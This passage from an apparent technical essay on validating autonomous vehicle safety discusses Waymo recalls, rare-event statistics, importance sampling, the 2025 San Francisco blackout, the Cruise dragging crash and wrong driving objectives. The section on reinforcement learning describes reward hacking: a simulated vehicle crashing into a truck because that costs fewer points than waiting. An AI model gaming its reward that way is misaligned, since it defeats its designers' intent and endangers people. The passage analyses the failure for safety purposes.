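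The filing also does not report how many closures vehicles handled correctly. The two recalls describe 13 events in 38 days and 11 events in 40 days, but Waymo's fleet and service area grew in between, and the first filing also mentions unspecified "other events". The June software may have reduced the rate of events per closure considerably or hardly at all, but it clearly did not solve the problem. The DMV stressed that the November incidents happened after corrective actions and despite an earlier restriction, while Waymo, according to Potter, called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

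These descriptions may be compatible. The 13 events of the first recall happened on only three days, seven of them on 18 May, so several vehicles may have entered the same closure, as three did near Burlingame. If so, the software failed at far fewer closures than there were vehicles involved. That would still be a concern, because vehicles with the same software and map may all make the same mistake until somebody intervenes, whereas a confusing row of cones misleads only some human drivers.

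### Work-zone and map-change datasets

Public research can show how well learned components handle roadworks, but not what caused any fault in Waymo's system. In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published ROADWork, a dataset of work zones in American cities. They found that general-purpose vision models performed poorly on it, including models that can search an image for any object named in words. Further training on work-zone images raised the average precision of object detection by more than 25 points. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed objects and false detections.

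The size of the gain suggests that ordinary training data leave out much of what matters in a work zone. The average precision after training is harder to translate into safety, because it counts missing one cone in a row of 20 the same as missing the only barrier across a ramp. The missed cone hardly matters if the vehicle still recognises the closure, so a safety case needs the share of *closures* that the vehicle recognises early enough.

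Ghosh and colleagues also predicted where a vehicle should drive through a work zone. About three quarters of the predicted paths were within half a degree of the recorded path, or roughly 90 cm at 100 metres. The remaining quarter is too many for a narrowed lane with workers beside it. Companies with large fleets probably have far more work-zone data, so their results may be better, but they have not published comparable figures.

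For *Trust, but Verify* (2021), Lambert and Hays searched more than nine months of fleet recordings from six North American cities for places where the map no longer matched the road. Real changes were too infrequent to train on, so they made training examples by altering the maps. Deleting a crosswalk from the map but not from the camera image, for example, simulates a crosswalk painted since the last survey. Networks trained on these artificial changes could also detect real ones.

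This result is useful because altering maps costs almost nothing, while repainting streets for a test is expensive. But Lambert and Hays concentrated on lane markings and crosswalks, which change permanently and lie flat on the road. A network could do well on those and still fail to recognise a ramp that a crew has closed with cones and a sign.

### Testing on later dates and in other places

If developers split their recordings at random into training and test data, both sets come from the same months and streets, so the test cannot measure how well the network handles change. Developers should instead train on recordings up to a certain date and test on later ones, and should also hold back whole cities or districts for testing. They need both splits because a network might handle next year's roadworks in Phoenix but not the different signs and barriers in Miami.

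Splitting by date also shows how quickly performance declines. In a hypothetical test, a network misses 0.5% of closures one month after its training data end and 0.8% after seven months. If the safety case sets a limit of 0.7% and the decline is steady, the developers have to retrain or collect new evidence by the fifth month. Construction is seasonal in many places, so they should compare results from the same time of year where they can.

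Several vehicles passing the same closure should count as one test. If 300 faultless passages come from 60 closures, the developer may be able to claim only that vehicles would enter fewer than about 5% of similar closures, rather than 1%.

Developers can test how a vehicle handles an outdated map by deliberately giving it one. With a trained driver at the wheel, the vehicle could drive today's streets using last year's map and encounter hundreds of real, unstaged changes. Testers would record how far away the vehicle was when it detected each mismatch between the map and the road, and what it did next. At 65 mph, stopping at a moderate 3 m/s² takes about 140 metres, so a vehicle that recognises a closure from 80 metres away would have to brake harder to stop in time.

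The vehicle also has to handle objects that are on the map but missing from the road. This is harder, because a sign the vehicle doesn't detect may be gone or may be hidden by a truck. The software therefore has to calculate which mapped objects should be visible from the vehicle's position, and treat an undetected object as evidence of a change only if it should be visible.

Remote staff cannot replace early detection. According to Infobae, remote help is not always enough when conditions change abruptly on high-speed roads. If an operator needs 10 seconds to understand the scene and respond, a vehicle at 65 mph travels 290 metres in that time. Remote assistance can help a vehicle leave a work zone safely, but it can keep the vehicle from entering only if the vehicle slows down first.

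### When to repeat the validation

A city can make part of the evidence for this class obsolete without any action by the developer, so a rule like Zoox's, which ties safety case updates to the developer's own changes, is not enough. A safety case should also name the events that trigger new tests, such as a new national sign standard, the start of the construction season, or a rise in disagreements between map and sensors per 1,000 km.

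This kind of trigger works only if vehicles record disagreements that had no consequences. If a vehicle detects a closure late but still avoids it, nobody will report an incident, but the event is valuable evidence about the next closure. Developers who wait for vehicles to enter closed lanes get far less data and learn from it later.

Tests after an incident should also cover related situations. In April Waymo's vehicles drove past signs at closed ramps, and in May they drove between cones on the freeway itself. The two situations give a perception network different inputs, but a list of the ways a crew can close part of a freeway would include both. After the April events, a developer could have tested the whole list before letting vehicles back onto freeways. The filing does not describe the tests Waymo ran at that point.

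### Limits the vehicle can enforce

Roadworks can be excluded from the ODD of a system that cannot handle them reliably, but the system must still recognise them to follow a rule such as "no active construction zones". A vehicle that fails to recognise a closed lane cannot detect that it is about to leave its ODD, so it cannot apply the rule.

By contrast, a vehicle can enforce a rule that excludes all freeways using only its position and a freeway map. This may explain why Waymo's two November restrictions had such different prospects of success. The restriction of 6 November was meant to reduce exposure to closures, but three vehicles entered closed lanes three days later. Vehicles can follow the freeway suspension of 11 November without recognising cones.

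Broad limits are expensive, so companies have a strong incentive to look for narrower ones. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, told the New York Times that airport trips account for "a huge fraction of the value" robotaxi companies can unlock, and that these trips require highways (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

Narrower limits can still be enforceable if they depend on facts the vehicle can reliably establish. A developer could exclude freeways during the hours when local crews usually work, or allow only sections that another fleet vehicle with a trained driver has checked within the past hour. The second rule would still miss a closure that began after the check. For each limit, the safety case has to show how often vehicles would still encounter a closure and what they would do.

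### Should road authorities publish closures?

The Phoenix closures were planned, and road authorities could publish such plans in advance in a form that vehicles can read. The US Department of Transportation supports a voluntary common format for this, the Work Zone Data Exchange. Publishing plans this way would also help human drivers, through their navigation apps, and authorities would not have to deal separately with every robotaxi company.

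Authorities have good reasons to do this, particularly on freeways, where there are fewer roads to cover and mistakes have worse consequences. However, it would take money and staff time, and small towns have little of either. It is also reasonable to ask why the public should pay to fix a weakness in a commercial product. A fair division might be for authorities to publish the closures they plan anyway, and for the companies to pay for anything more precise.

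Even a good feed would be incomplete. Crews start late, finish early or close a different lane from the one in the plan, and burst pipes and crashes close lanes without notice. The closures missing from the feed are likely to be the improvised ones, with fewer cones and no advance signs, so a feed that lists 90% of closures may prevent fewer than 90% of entries. Suppose that without a feed, vehicles would enter 10 of every 1,000 closures, including 5 of the 100 that the feed doesn't list. If the feed lets them avoid all of the other 900, it halves the number of entries, from ten to five.

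For the same reason, a vehicle should use a feed only to become more cautious. A listed closure is a good reason to take another route, but a missing entry is weak evidence that the road is open. A planner that learned to rely on missing entries would give less weight to cones where the feed had missed a closure.

A safety case cannot assume that authorities will publish closures, because the developer does not control the authorities and they have no duty to keep its evidence valid. The safety case can rely on a closure feed if the developer has measured the feed's coverage. The developer can measure this for each authority by comparing every closure the fleet encounters with the feed's entries at that moment. The comparison would miss closures that the vehicles failed to notice, so people would also have to review a sample of the recordings.

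## Rare events

A driver coming the wrong way down a motorway is a typical *rare event*. Engineers can describe it in advance and specify a sensible response (brake and move aside), but ordinary driving provides too few examples to train or test the system.

I. J. Good's estimate, described in the section on unknown environments, gives the rate at which vehicles meet kinds of event that nobody has listed. For a listed event, developers need to know how often it happens and how often the vehicle would handle it badly.

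### Long tails and heavy tails

Engineers often use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of driving event that are each rare but together much more frequent. If 10,000 kinds of event each happen once in 100 million miles, a vehicle meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average. A developer who prepares the vehicle for 100 of these kinds has covered only 1% of the encounters.

A heavy tail is a mathematical property. Abrecht and colleagues describe it as a tail whose probabilities are not exponentially bounded, so that very large events become rarer only slowly as their size increases. Here are two hypothetical distributions for the size of a traffic disruption, both with an average of 1:

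Light tail: P(X > x) = e^(−x)

Heavy tail: P(X > x) = 1 / (1 + x)²

| Disruption larger than | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the average | 1 in 148 | 1 in 36 |
| 10 times the average | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 121 |
| 20 times the average | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 441 |

A log of 20 disruptions, none larger than five times the average, could easily come from either a light-tailed or a heavy-tailed distribution. If the tail is heavy, the developers have to plan for a disruption 20 times the average, which they could safely ignore if the tail were light.

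### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity harms training as well as testing. Each training step calculates a correction to the network's parameters from each example, then applies the average. They divide the examples into normal ones, whose corrections average out to zero, and critical ones, whose corrections do not. Averaging over the critical examples alone gives the same expected result with less random variation. If the size of a correction does not depend on whether the example is critical, and critical examples make up a share ρ of the data, the variance falls by a factor of at least 1/ρ, which is a million when one example in a million is critical.

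A simplified case explains the factor. Suppose each normal scene pushes a parameter up or down by 1 at random, while each critical scene pushes it up by 1. Over a million scenes, one of them critical, the random pushes typically add up to a net change of about 1,000 in one direction or the other, compared with 1 from the critical scene. The total from the critical scenes matches the random net change only after about a trillion scenes, when both are about a million. If the developers could pick out the critical scenes in advance, they would have a useful push after the first million scenes.

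The assumption behind the factor is most plausible early in training, as Liu and Feng acknowledge. A network that already handles ordinary scenes well gets only small corrections from them, so the factor probably overstates the difficulty later.

Picking out the critical scenes is also difficult. The network has to learn from near misses as well as crashes, and even in a recording of a crash, the first several seconds may contain nothing critical. Liu and Feng add that research on unbalanced image data usually deals with ratios of about 100 to 1, whereas in driving the ratio can be about a million to 1.

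Liu and Feng see two other ways forward. A system could reason from ordinary situations to rare ones, as people do after less than 100 hours of driving practice, or critical situations could be made less frequent. They suggest roadside sensors for the second approach, but an operating restriction has the same effect. In April 2026, a Waymo vehicle entered a flooded lane in San Antonio. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the software could recognise standing water and slow down, but could still drive into it on faster roads. While it worked on a remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and restricted access to areas prone to flash floods. These restrictions reduce how often its vehicles encounter floods, but they don't improve the software's ability to handle them.

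### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle fails with probability p each time a certain event occurs. The probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

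This *rule of three* gives the earlier figures for 3,000 stop sign approaches and 60 secret test objects. It also applies to distances, with n as the number of miles and p as the failure rate per mile.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet has to drive

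3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the bound for one failure is roughly 4.7/n.

Large fleets can now drive such distances, but not with one version of the software. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot, 2020) notes that every software change undermines the evidence gathered so far. Total mileage also provides little evidence about any particular event. If wrong-way drivers accounted for 1% of deaths, a fleet would need 27.5 billion miles to show that its rate of such deaths is no higher than that of human drivers. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) calls validation by mileage infeasible. That is hard to dispute for deaths from a single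 cause, but crash statistics from deployed fleets can provide more evidence about minor collisions, which are far more common.

The rule requires much less testing when testers can stage the event. Suppose a vehicle meets a wrong-way driver once in 10 million miles, and the developers want to show that it fails in such encounters less than once in a billion miles. On the road, this would take 3 billion miles without a failure. But the failure rate is the frequency of the event multiplied by the probability of failing when it happens, as with the secret test objects, so that probability only has to be below 1%. The developers can show this with 300 realistic staged encounters without a failure, provided they have a reliable figure for the frequency.

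### Importance sampling

Developers can stage many more encounters in a simulator than on a test track. They can also use importance sampling, which means making dangerous behaviour by other road users more common in the simulation and then correcting the result for the increase.

Suppose a vehicle crashes once in a million kilometres of real driving. After N crashes, the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√N, so an error of 10% requires 100 crashes, or 100 million km. In the simulator, other drivers cut in and brake so often that the vehicle crashes once in 100 km, and 10,000 km produce 100 crashes. Each of these counts only with a weight:

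w = p / q

where p is the probability of the simulated behaviour on real roads and q its probability in the simulator. In this example every weight is 1/10,000. The weighted crashes add up to 100/10,000 = 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 km gives one crash per million kilometres, the correct answer from a ten-thousandth of the driving.

If the weights are wrong, the estimated crash rate is wrong too. For example, if real drivers cut in three times as often as the developers believe, the true crash rate from cut-ins is three times their estimate. Running the simulation for longer would reduce the stated margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

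Correct weights can also make the estimate unreliable if they are very uneven. Suppose 99 of the crashes have a weight of 1/100,000 and one has a weight of 1/100. That one crash supplies 91% of the estimate, and a second set of simulations that missed it would give a rate less than a tenth as high. Uneven weights are hard to avoid in long scenes, because the weights of successive decisions multiply. If a simulator alters 50 decisions, and each multiplies the weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the average weight stays at 1 but the average squared weight grows to 1.25⁵⁰, or about 70,000. The developers then need roughly 70,000 times as many runs for the same precision. Liu and Feng say this growth is why most such methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

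Reweighting simulated scenarios to match how often they occur on real roads cannot correct errors in the simulator's physics or sensor models. For example, if the simulated road has more grip than wet asphalt, the vehicle might crash in 2% of simulated cut-ins but 5% of real ones. The estimated crash rate would then be 40% of the true rate, even if the developers knew exactly how often other drivers cut in.

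Karunakaran and colleagues trained a program to control a simulated pedestrian at a crossing, choosing among 40 speeds up to 10 m/s. They rewarded it whenever the approaching car came closer than a calculated safe distance, so it learned to cause such encounters. They compute the probability that the car meets its specification by dividing the number of successful scenarios by the total. Unless scenarios are weighted by how likely they are, this ratio falls as the pedestrian gets better at causing failures, even though the car's software stays the same. It also counts a pedestrian moving at 10 m/s, roughly the pace of an Olympic sprinter, the same as one walking. Such a search is good for finding weaknesses to fix, but its pass rate does not estimate how often the car would fail on the road.

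### Adversarial traffic and generated scenes

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues combined both ideas in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the simulated drivers around a vehicle to make hostile manoeuvres at critical moments, and removed the non-critical moments from the training data. This applies the first of Liu and Feng's approaches to the traffic instead of the vehicle. They also drove a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic added in its software. They reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic.

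That is a large gain, and the method keeps the weights manageable by altering only safety-critical moments. The accuracy of the resulting crash rate still depends on how well the model of normal driving reproduces the frequency of dangerous behaviour. Simulated vehicles also test only the planning software, not the cameras.

In 2025 Waymo researchers released WOD-E2E, a benchmark for end-to-end driving. It contains 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours of driving, showing situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Because a rare scene often allows several good responses, the score measures how closely a planned path matches paths that human raters have judged, not just the path the recorded vehicle took.

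If a system produced no unacceptable plan in 4,021 independent segments, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 0.07% on scenes like these. But the segments cover many kinds of event, so the bound for any single kind would be much weaker. The recording also continues the same way whatever the system plans. If a plan would have brought the vehicle too close to a fallen cyclist, the next frame does not show the consequences, so the benchmark cannot test whether the system would recover from its own mistake.

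Simulators that generate scenes can respond to the vehicle's actions. In February 2026 Waymo presented a model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates matching camera and lidar data for events its fleet is very unlikely to record, such as a tornado. This solves the shortage of examples, but developers who generate 1,000 tornadoes still need weather records to determine how much weight to give each one, and evidence that the generated sensor data for debris resembles data from real debris.

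### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A single dark light is an infrastructure failure that Waymo had planned for by designing its vehicles to treat the junction as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, a vehicle requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before proceeding.

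Waymo (2026) later described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area. For the first few hours they had no notable difficulty. At about 5 p.m., the requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number, the answers took longer, and some vehicles stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

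The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, not vehicles, and some vehicles stopped more than once. Waymo says some of the stops were caused by ordinary congestion and over 96% ended with the vehicle driving on autonomously. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals.

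*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power failure, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo vehicle held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency says it cannot fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power failure, and believes that staff left many incidents unrecorded because they had more urgent work.

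Nobody could have predicted this from average failure rates. Two fleets of 800 vehicles could have the same rates per vehicle and per mile but very different chances of many vehicles being stuck at once. In the first fleet, each vehicle is stuck for a random 0.01% of the time, independently of the others. At any moment, an average of 0.08 vehicles are stuck, and the chance that five or more are stuck together is about one in 40 million. In the second fleet, vehicles get stuck only during power failures, which take up 0.1% of the time and leave each vehicle stuck with a probability of 10%. Each vehicle is still stuck for 0.01% of the time on average, but about 80 are stuck at once during a power failure.

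The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the vehicles can handle dark junctions. But they count as a single trial of how the fleet copes with a power failure, because they all happened during the same one, just as several vehicles passing the same closure count as a single trial.

A queue helps explain why the fleet managed for hours and then got into difficulty. Suppose remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute and normally get 20. If a small power failure raises the number to 25, vehicles still get prompt answers. If a large one raises it to 40, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 vehicles are waiting, and the latest will wait ten minutes. In reality the growth would slow down, because waiting vehicles send no new requests, but by then they are blocking junctions. Waymo says its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had been effective in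 smaller outages. That is weak evidence about a large outage, because the backlog starts to build only when requests exceed what staff can answer.

The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. According to SFCTA, the company declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with real figures. Philip Koopman's assessment in Fortune (2025) is consistent with a queue. He saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them may require moving certain vehicles first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each vehicle separately.

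Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. According to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), the company told the hearing that its vehicles can then cross dark junctions without asking remote staff. These changes address the cause of the backlog, but they do not protect the fleet from other shared causes, such as empty batteries. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo vehicles ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco again over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026.

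### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Outsiders know more about this crash than about most because Cruise published an investigation it had commissioned. According to Koopman (2024), it consists of a 109-page report by a law firm and a redacted 86-page technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, that the system failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. It therefore drove on when it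 should have made an emergency stop.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) follows the chain from an earlier point. Testers could have staged each link:

| Link in the chain | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The software did not recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian | Simulated collisions between other road users |
| It lost track of her after that collision | A dummy that falls close to the vehicle, partly hidden |
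| It no longer took the presumed pedestrian into account when the car began to move again | Staged impacts, followed by the vehicle's normal response to a crash |
| It did not detect her under the car, although a camera could see part of her legs | Moving off with a dummy in that position |

Each of these events is easy to imagine, and human drivers hit pedestrians every day. But the whole sequence is so rare that a developer might dismiss it after multiplying the probabilities. Suppose another car throws a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path once in 100 million miles, the tracker loses a pedestrian in 1% of cases, and the collision software misjudges 1% of impacts. If these events were independent, all three would coincide once in a trillion miles.

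But the errors are not independent, because a person lying against the car is difficult both for the tracker and for the collision software. The correct calculation uses the probability of each event given the ones before it:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If each error has a probability of 50% once a person is lying there, the sequence happens once in 400 million miles, or 2,500 times as often. Developers can estimate these conditional probabilities only by testing the steps in order, starting each test in the state the previous failure left. The separate tests in the table would reveal individual weaknesses but would not give the probability of the whole sequence.

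*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Waiting would have prevented the dragging. In the power failure two years later, waiting for confirmation kept vehicles standing at junctions. Both lessons can be right, because crashes with pedestrians are few and the harm from moving too early is severe, whereas requests at dark junctions may come in by the hundred. Remote staff have to answer requests about pedestrian crashes before those from dark junctions. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems. An earthquake would test that system severely, since both kinds of request could arrive together.

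### From a scenario catalogue to a fleet exercise

A safety case for rare events should start with a catalogue that lists each event's estimated frequency and the source of the estimate. Fleet recordings are a poor source because they capture few such events, but other organisations have often kept records for decades.

| Event | Where a frequency could come from | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-way driver on a motorway | Police and road authority records | Weighted simulation |
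| Pedestrian thrown into the lane | Crash databases | Staged sequence with a dummy |
| Flash flood on a fast road | Weather and river records | Track test, plus a check that the weather limits apply in time |
| Power failure across a city | Records of the electricity company | Fleet-level stress test |

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on finding critical scenarios. Some of the methods they include combine a triggering condition, such as glare, with a traffic situation in which an error would probably cause harm, such as a short gap to the car ahead. For these combinations, too, developers should not simply multiply frequencies, because the condition and the situation may be related. Low sun, for example, coincides with commuter traffic for much of the year. If glare affects 2% of driving and short gaps occur in 5%, multiplying gives 0.1%. If gaps are short in 15% of the driving with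 glare, however, the two occur together in 0.3% of driving.

Weighted simulation can estimate how often the vehicle fails. Developers should also report what share of the estimated failure rate comes from the few crashes with the largest weights, and how much the estimate changes if the assumed frequencies are wrong by a factor of two or three. If the estimate depends on one crash out of 100, that is a reason to simulate more scenes of that kind.

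Track tests are for checking the simulator, because a few dozen runs without a collision would give far too weak a bound on the rate of most rare events. Testers learn more if they repeat simulated scenes on the track and compare how far away the vehicle detects the hazard, when it brakes and where it stops. Every run then measures the simulator's error, even if nothing goes wrong. The scenes should include those with the largest weights, where an error would distort the estimate most.

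A fleet-level stress test puts many vehicles into the same state at once. Testers can simulate most of it, as long as real remote staff answer the vehicles' requests and real dispatchers call the hotline. They would record the longest wait, the number of vehicles blocking routes to hospitals and fire stations, and how long Waymo or another operator takes to respond to emergency services. At the March hearing, a city supervisor contrasted waits of 50 minutes with the 30-second response that he said a new state law requires.

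Opinions differ on who should demand such tests. Waymo told the commission that the power failure raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking, and that the company had already identified improvements. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that match the size of the fleet, and exercises with public agencies to test them. Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the fleet can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

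The case for an outside requirement is strong, because the emergency services deal with many of the consequences of a failed response and cannot see how long most stops last or where they happen. An earthquake could also bring down the mobile network, and vehicles could then not receive answers from remote staff or a message that the region has lost power. An exercise should therefore include a loss of communications. Operators should also repeat the exercise as their fleets grow. In the queue example, a small power failure produced 25 requests a minute and the staff could answer 30. If the fleet doubled and the number of staff stayed the same, the same power failure would produce 50 requests a minute, 20 more than the staff could answer.

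## Wrong or incomplete driving objectives

A vehicle can detect everything that matters in a scene and still drive badly because its software pursues the wrong goal. Such failures form the class *wrong objective*. Amodei and colleagues listed a faulty objective function first among their three sources of accidents.

In February 2022, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving traffic or pedestrians nearby. This is a clear example of a wrong driving objective because Tesla had included the feature deliberately. Training the software on more images of stop signs would not have fixed the problem, so the company switched the feature off.

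### Intended, specified and implemented behaviour

*Intended* behaviour is what the vehicle ought to do, *specified* behaviour is what the developers wrote down, and *implemented* behaviour is what the vehicle actually does. The three can differ, as in this hypothetical case of a fire engine approaching from behind:

| Behaviour | Fire engine approaching from behind |
|---|---|
| Intended | The fire engine gets past without delay |
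| Specified | The vehicle pulls to the right and stops within five seconds of detecting the siren |
| Implemented | The vehicle stops within five seconds, sometimes before it has pulled over |

On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, a vehicle that meets the specification exactly will block the fire engine. Verification cannot find this error because it only checks that the vehicle meets the specification, so someone also has to review the specification against what firefighters need.

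Stopping before pulling over does violate the specification, so verification should find it. The cause might be an ordinary software defect. But if the planner is a learned component, training may have rewarded a quick stop more than a move to the right. A network trains on a numerical substitute for the written requirement, and a poor substitute also counts as a wrong objective.

### How objectives enter the software

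Training minimises a *loss function*, which turns each error into a number. Suppose a box lies in the middle of a wide lane. Half of the recorded drivers pass it 1.5 metres to the left, and half pass it 1.5 metres to the right. If the loss is the squared distance from the recorded path, a network that outputs a single position x has an average loss of

½(x − 1.5)² + ½(x + 1.5)² = x² + 2.25

The loss is smallest at x = 0, where the box is. More recordings of the same kind would not change this. Developers can avoid the problem by having the network output several possible paths, each with a probability.

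A system trained to imitate human drivers also learns their habits. If the recorded drivers usually exceed the speed limit by 5 mph, a system that imitates them accurately will too. Developers can remove the speeding drivers from the data, but they first have to decide that speeding is unwanted.

A network can also match human drivers' actions almost all the time and still be useless. A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light produces 300 frames at ten frames per second, and the driver stays stopped in 299 of them. A network that always repeats the previous action matches the driver in 99.7% of the frames but never starts moving. In 2019, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described this inertia in simulated cars trained by imitation.

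In reinforcement learning, the system learns from a numerical reward instead of a recorded driver, and tries to increase that reward by trial and error, usually in simulation. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. For example, suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for every second it waits and 50 points for a crash, which ends the simulation. If a broken-down truck blocks it for 100 seconds, it loses 100 points by waiting but only 50 by immediately driving into the truck.

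A larger penalty removes this loophole but may still allow far too many crashes. If the vehicle earns 1 point per metre and loses 10,000 per crash, it scores higher by crashing every 11 km than by staying parked. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues included this kind of calculation among eight sanity checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They applied the checks to reward functions from published driving research and found flaws in nearly all of them. This suggests the mistake is easy to make, but it is weaker evidence of how common the mistake is in deployed vehicles, because companies rarely publish the reward functions they use.

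### Two passed tests and a closed lane

Many planners compare possible actions using penalties that engineers set by hand. In an invented example, perception gives a probability of 0.3 that the next lane is closed. The penalty is 10 for entering a closed lane and 4 for staying behind slow traffic.

| Action | Cost if the lane is open (0.7) | Cost if the lane is closed (0.3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
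| Enter the lane | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Stay behind slow traffic | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Entering has the lower expected cost, so the vehicle enters.

Testing perception and planning separately would find nothing wrong. Perception testers collect 1,000 situations in which the software reported a 0.3 probability that the lane was closed, and find that it was closed in 300 of them, so the reported probabilities are correct. Planning testers tell the planner for certain whether each lane is open or closed. It enters every open lane and stays out of every closed one, because 10 is more than 4. When perception and planning are combined, the vehicle drives into 300 closed lanes in those 1,000 situations.

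A test of the whole vehicle would reveal the problem if it counted entries into closed lanes. If it used the planner's own penalties, the vehicle's choice would score better, with a total penalty of 3,000 for entering against 4,000 for staying.

The planner enters whenever the probability of a closure is below

p* = cost of staying / cost of entering a closed lane = 4/10 = 0.4

With a better detector, the vehicle would enter fewer closed lanes because fewer would be in doubt, but the threshold would stay at 0.4. The threshold also changes with traffic. If a merging truck raises the penalty for staying to 12, the vehicle will enter a lane it has correctly identified as closed. Waymo's filing of 2 July on construction zones, published by NHTSA, lists two causes, one of which is that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Penalties like these could produce that problem.

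Developers cannot solve this by setting heavy penalties for every risky move, because excessive caution causes crashes too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes of driverless Waymo vehicles that caused an injury or triggered an airbag. Most involved serious mistakes by other drivers, and when the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always by being too cautious. In October 2025 a routing error sent a vehicle that was not qualified for freeways onto US Route 101. Stopping is a sensible response for a vehicle outside its operational design domain (ODD), but not in a freeway lane. This one stopped in the right lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

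### The flooded road

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because, on higher-speed roads, a vehicle "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that may be impassable (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). On 20 April, an unoccupied vehicle detected such flooding on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo imposed operating restrictions the same day.

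This looks more like a wrong objective than a perception failure, because the vehicle detected the water and responded to it. The link with road speed also suggests a deliberate trade-off. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, so developers might reasonably design a planner to penalize stopping more heavily there.

Speed could matter simply because a faster vehicle has less time to react, although a car travelling at 40 mph needs only about 53 metres to stop when braking at a moderate 3 m/s². Waymo did not report the distance at which the vehicle detected the water, and the field for the cause is blank.

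The phrase "potentially untraversable" does not rule out that the software badly underestimated the water's depth, in which case slowing down might have been the right response to the wrong information. Developers would then need to test depth estimates on water of known depth. If the software had detected a serious chance of deep water and the planner continued anyway, they would need to change the planner's penalties or the rule.

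Floods are also rare, so the fleet had few examples to learn from. More examples would not have helped, because the planner's objective defined slowing down as the correct response. The evidence in the filing best supports wrong objective as the primary class and rare event as the secondary one.

NHTSA's earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a similar case from September 2025, in which a Waymo vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. That vehicle, too, would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected the hazard and slowed down.

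### The officer behind the traffic

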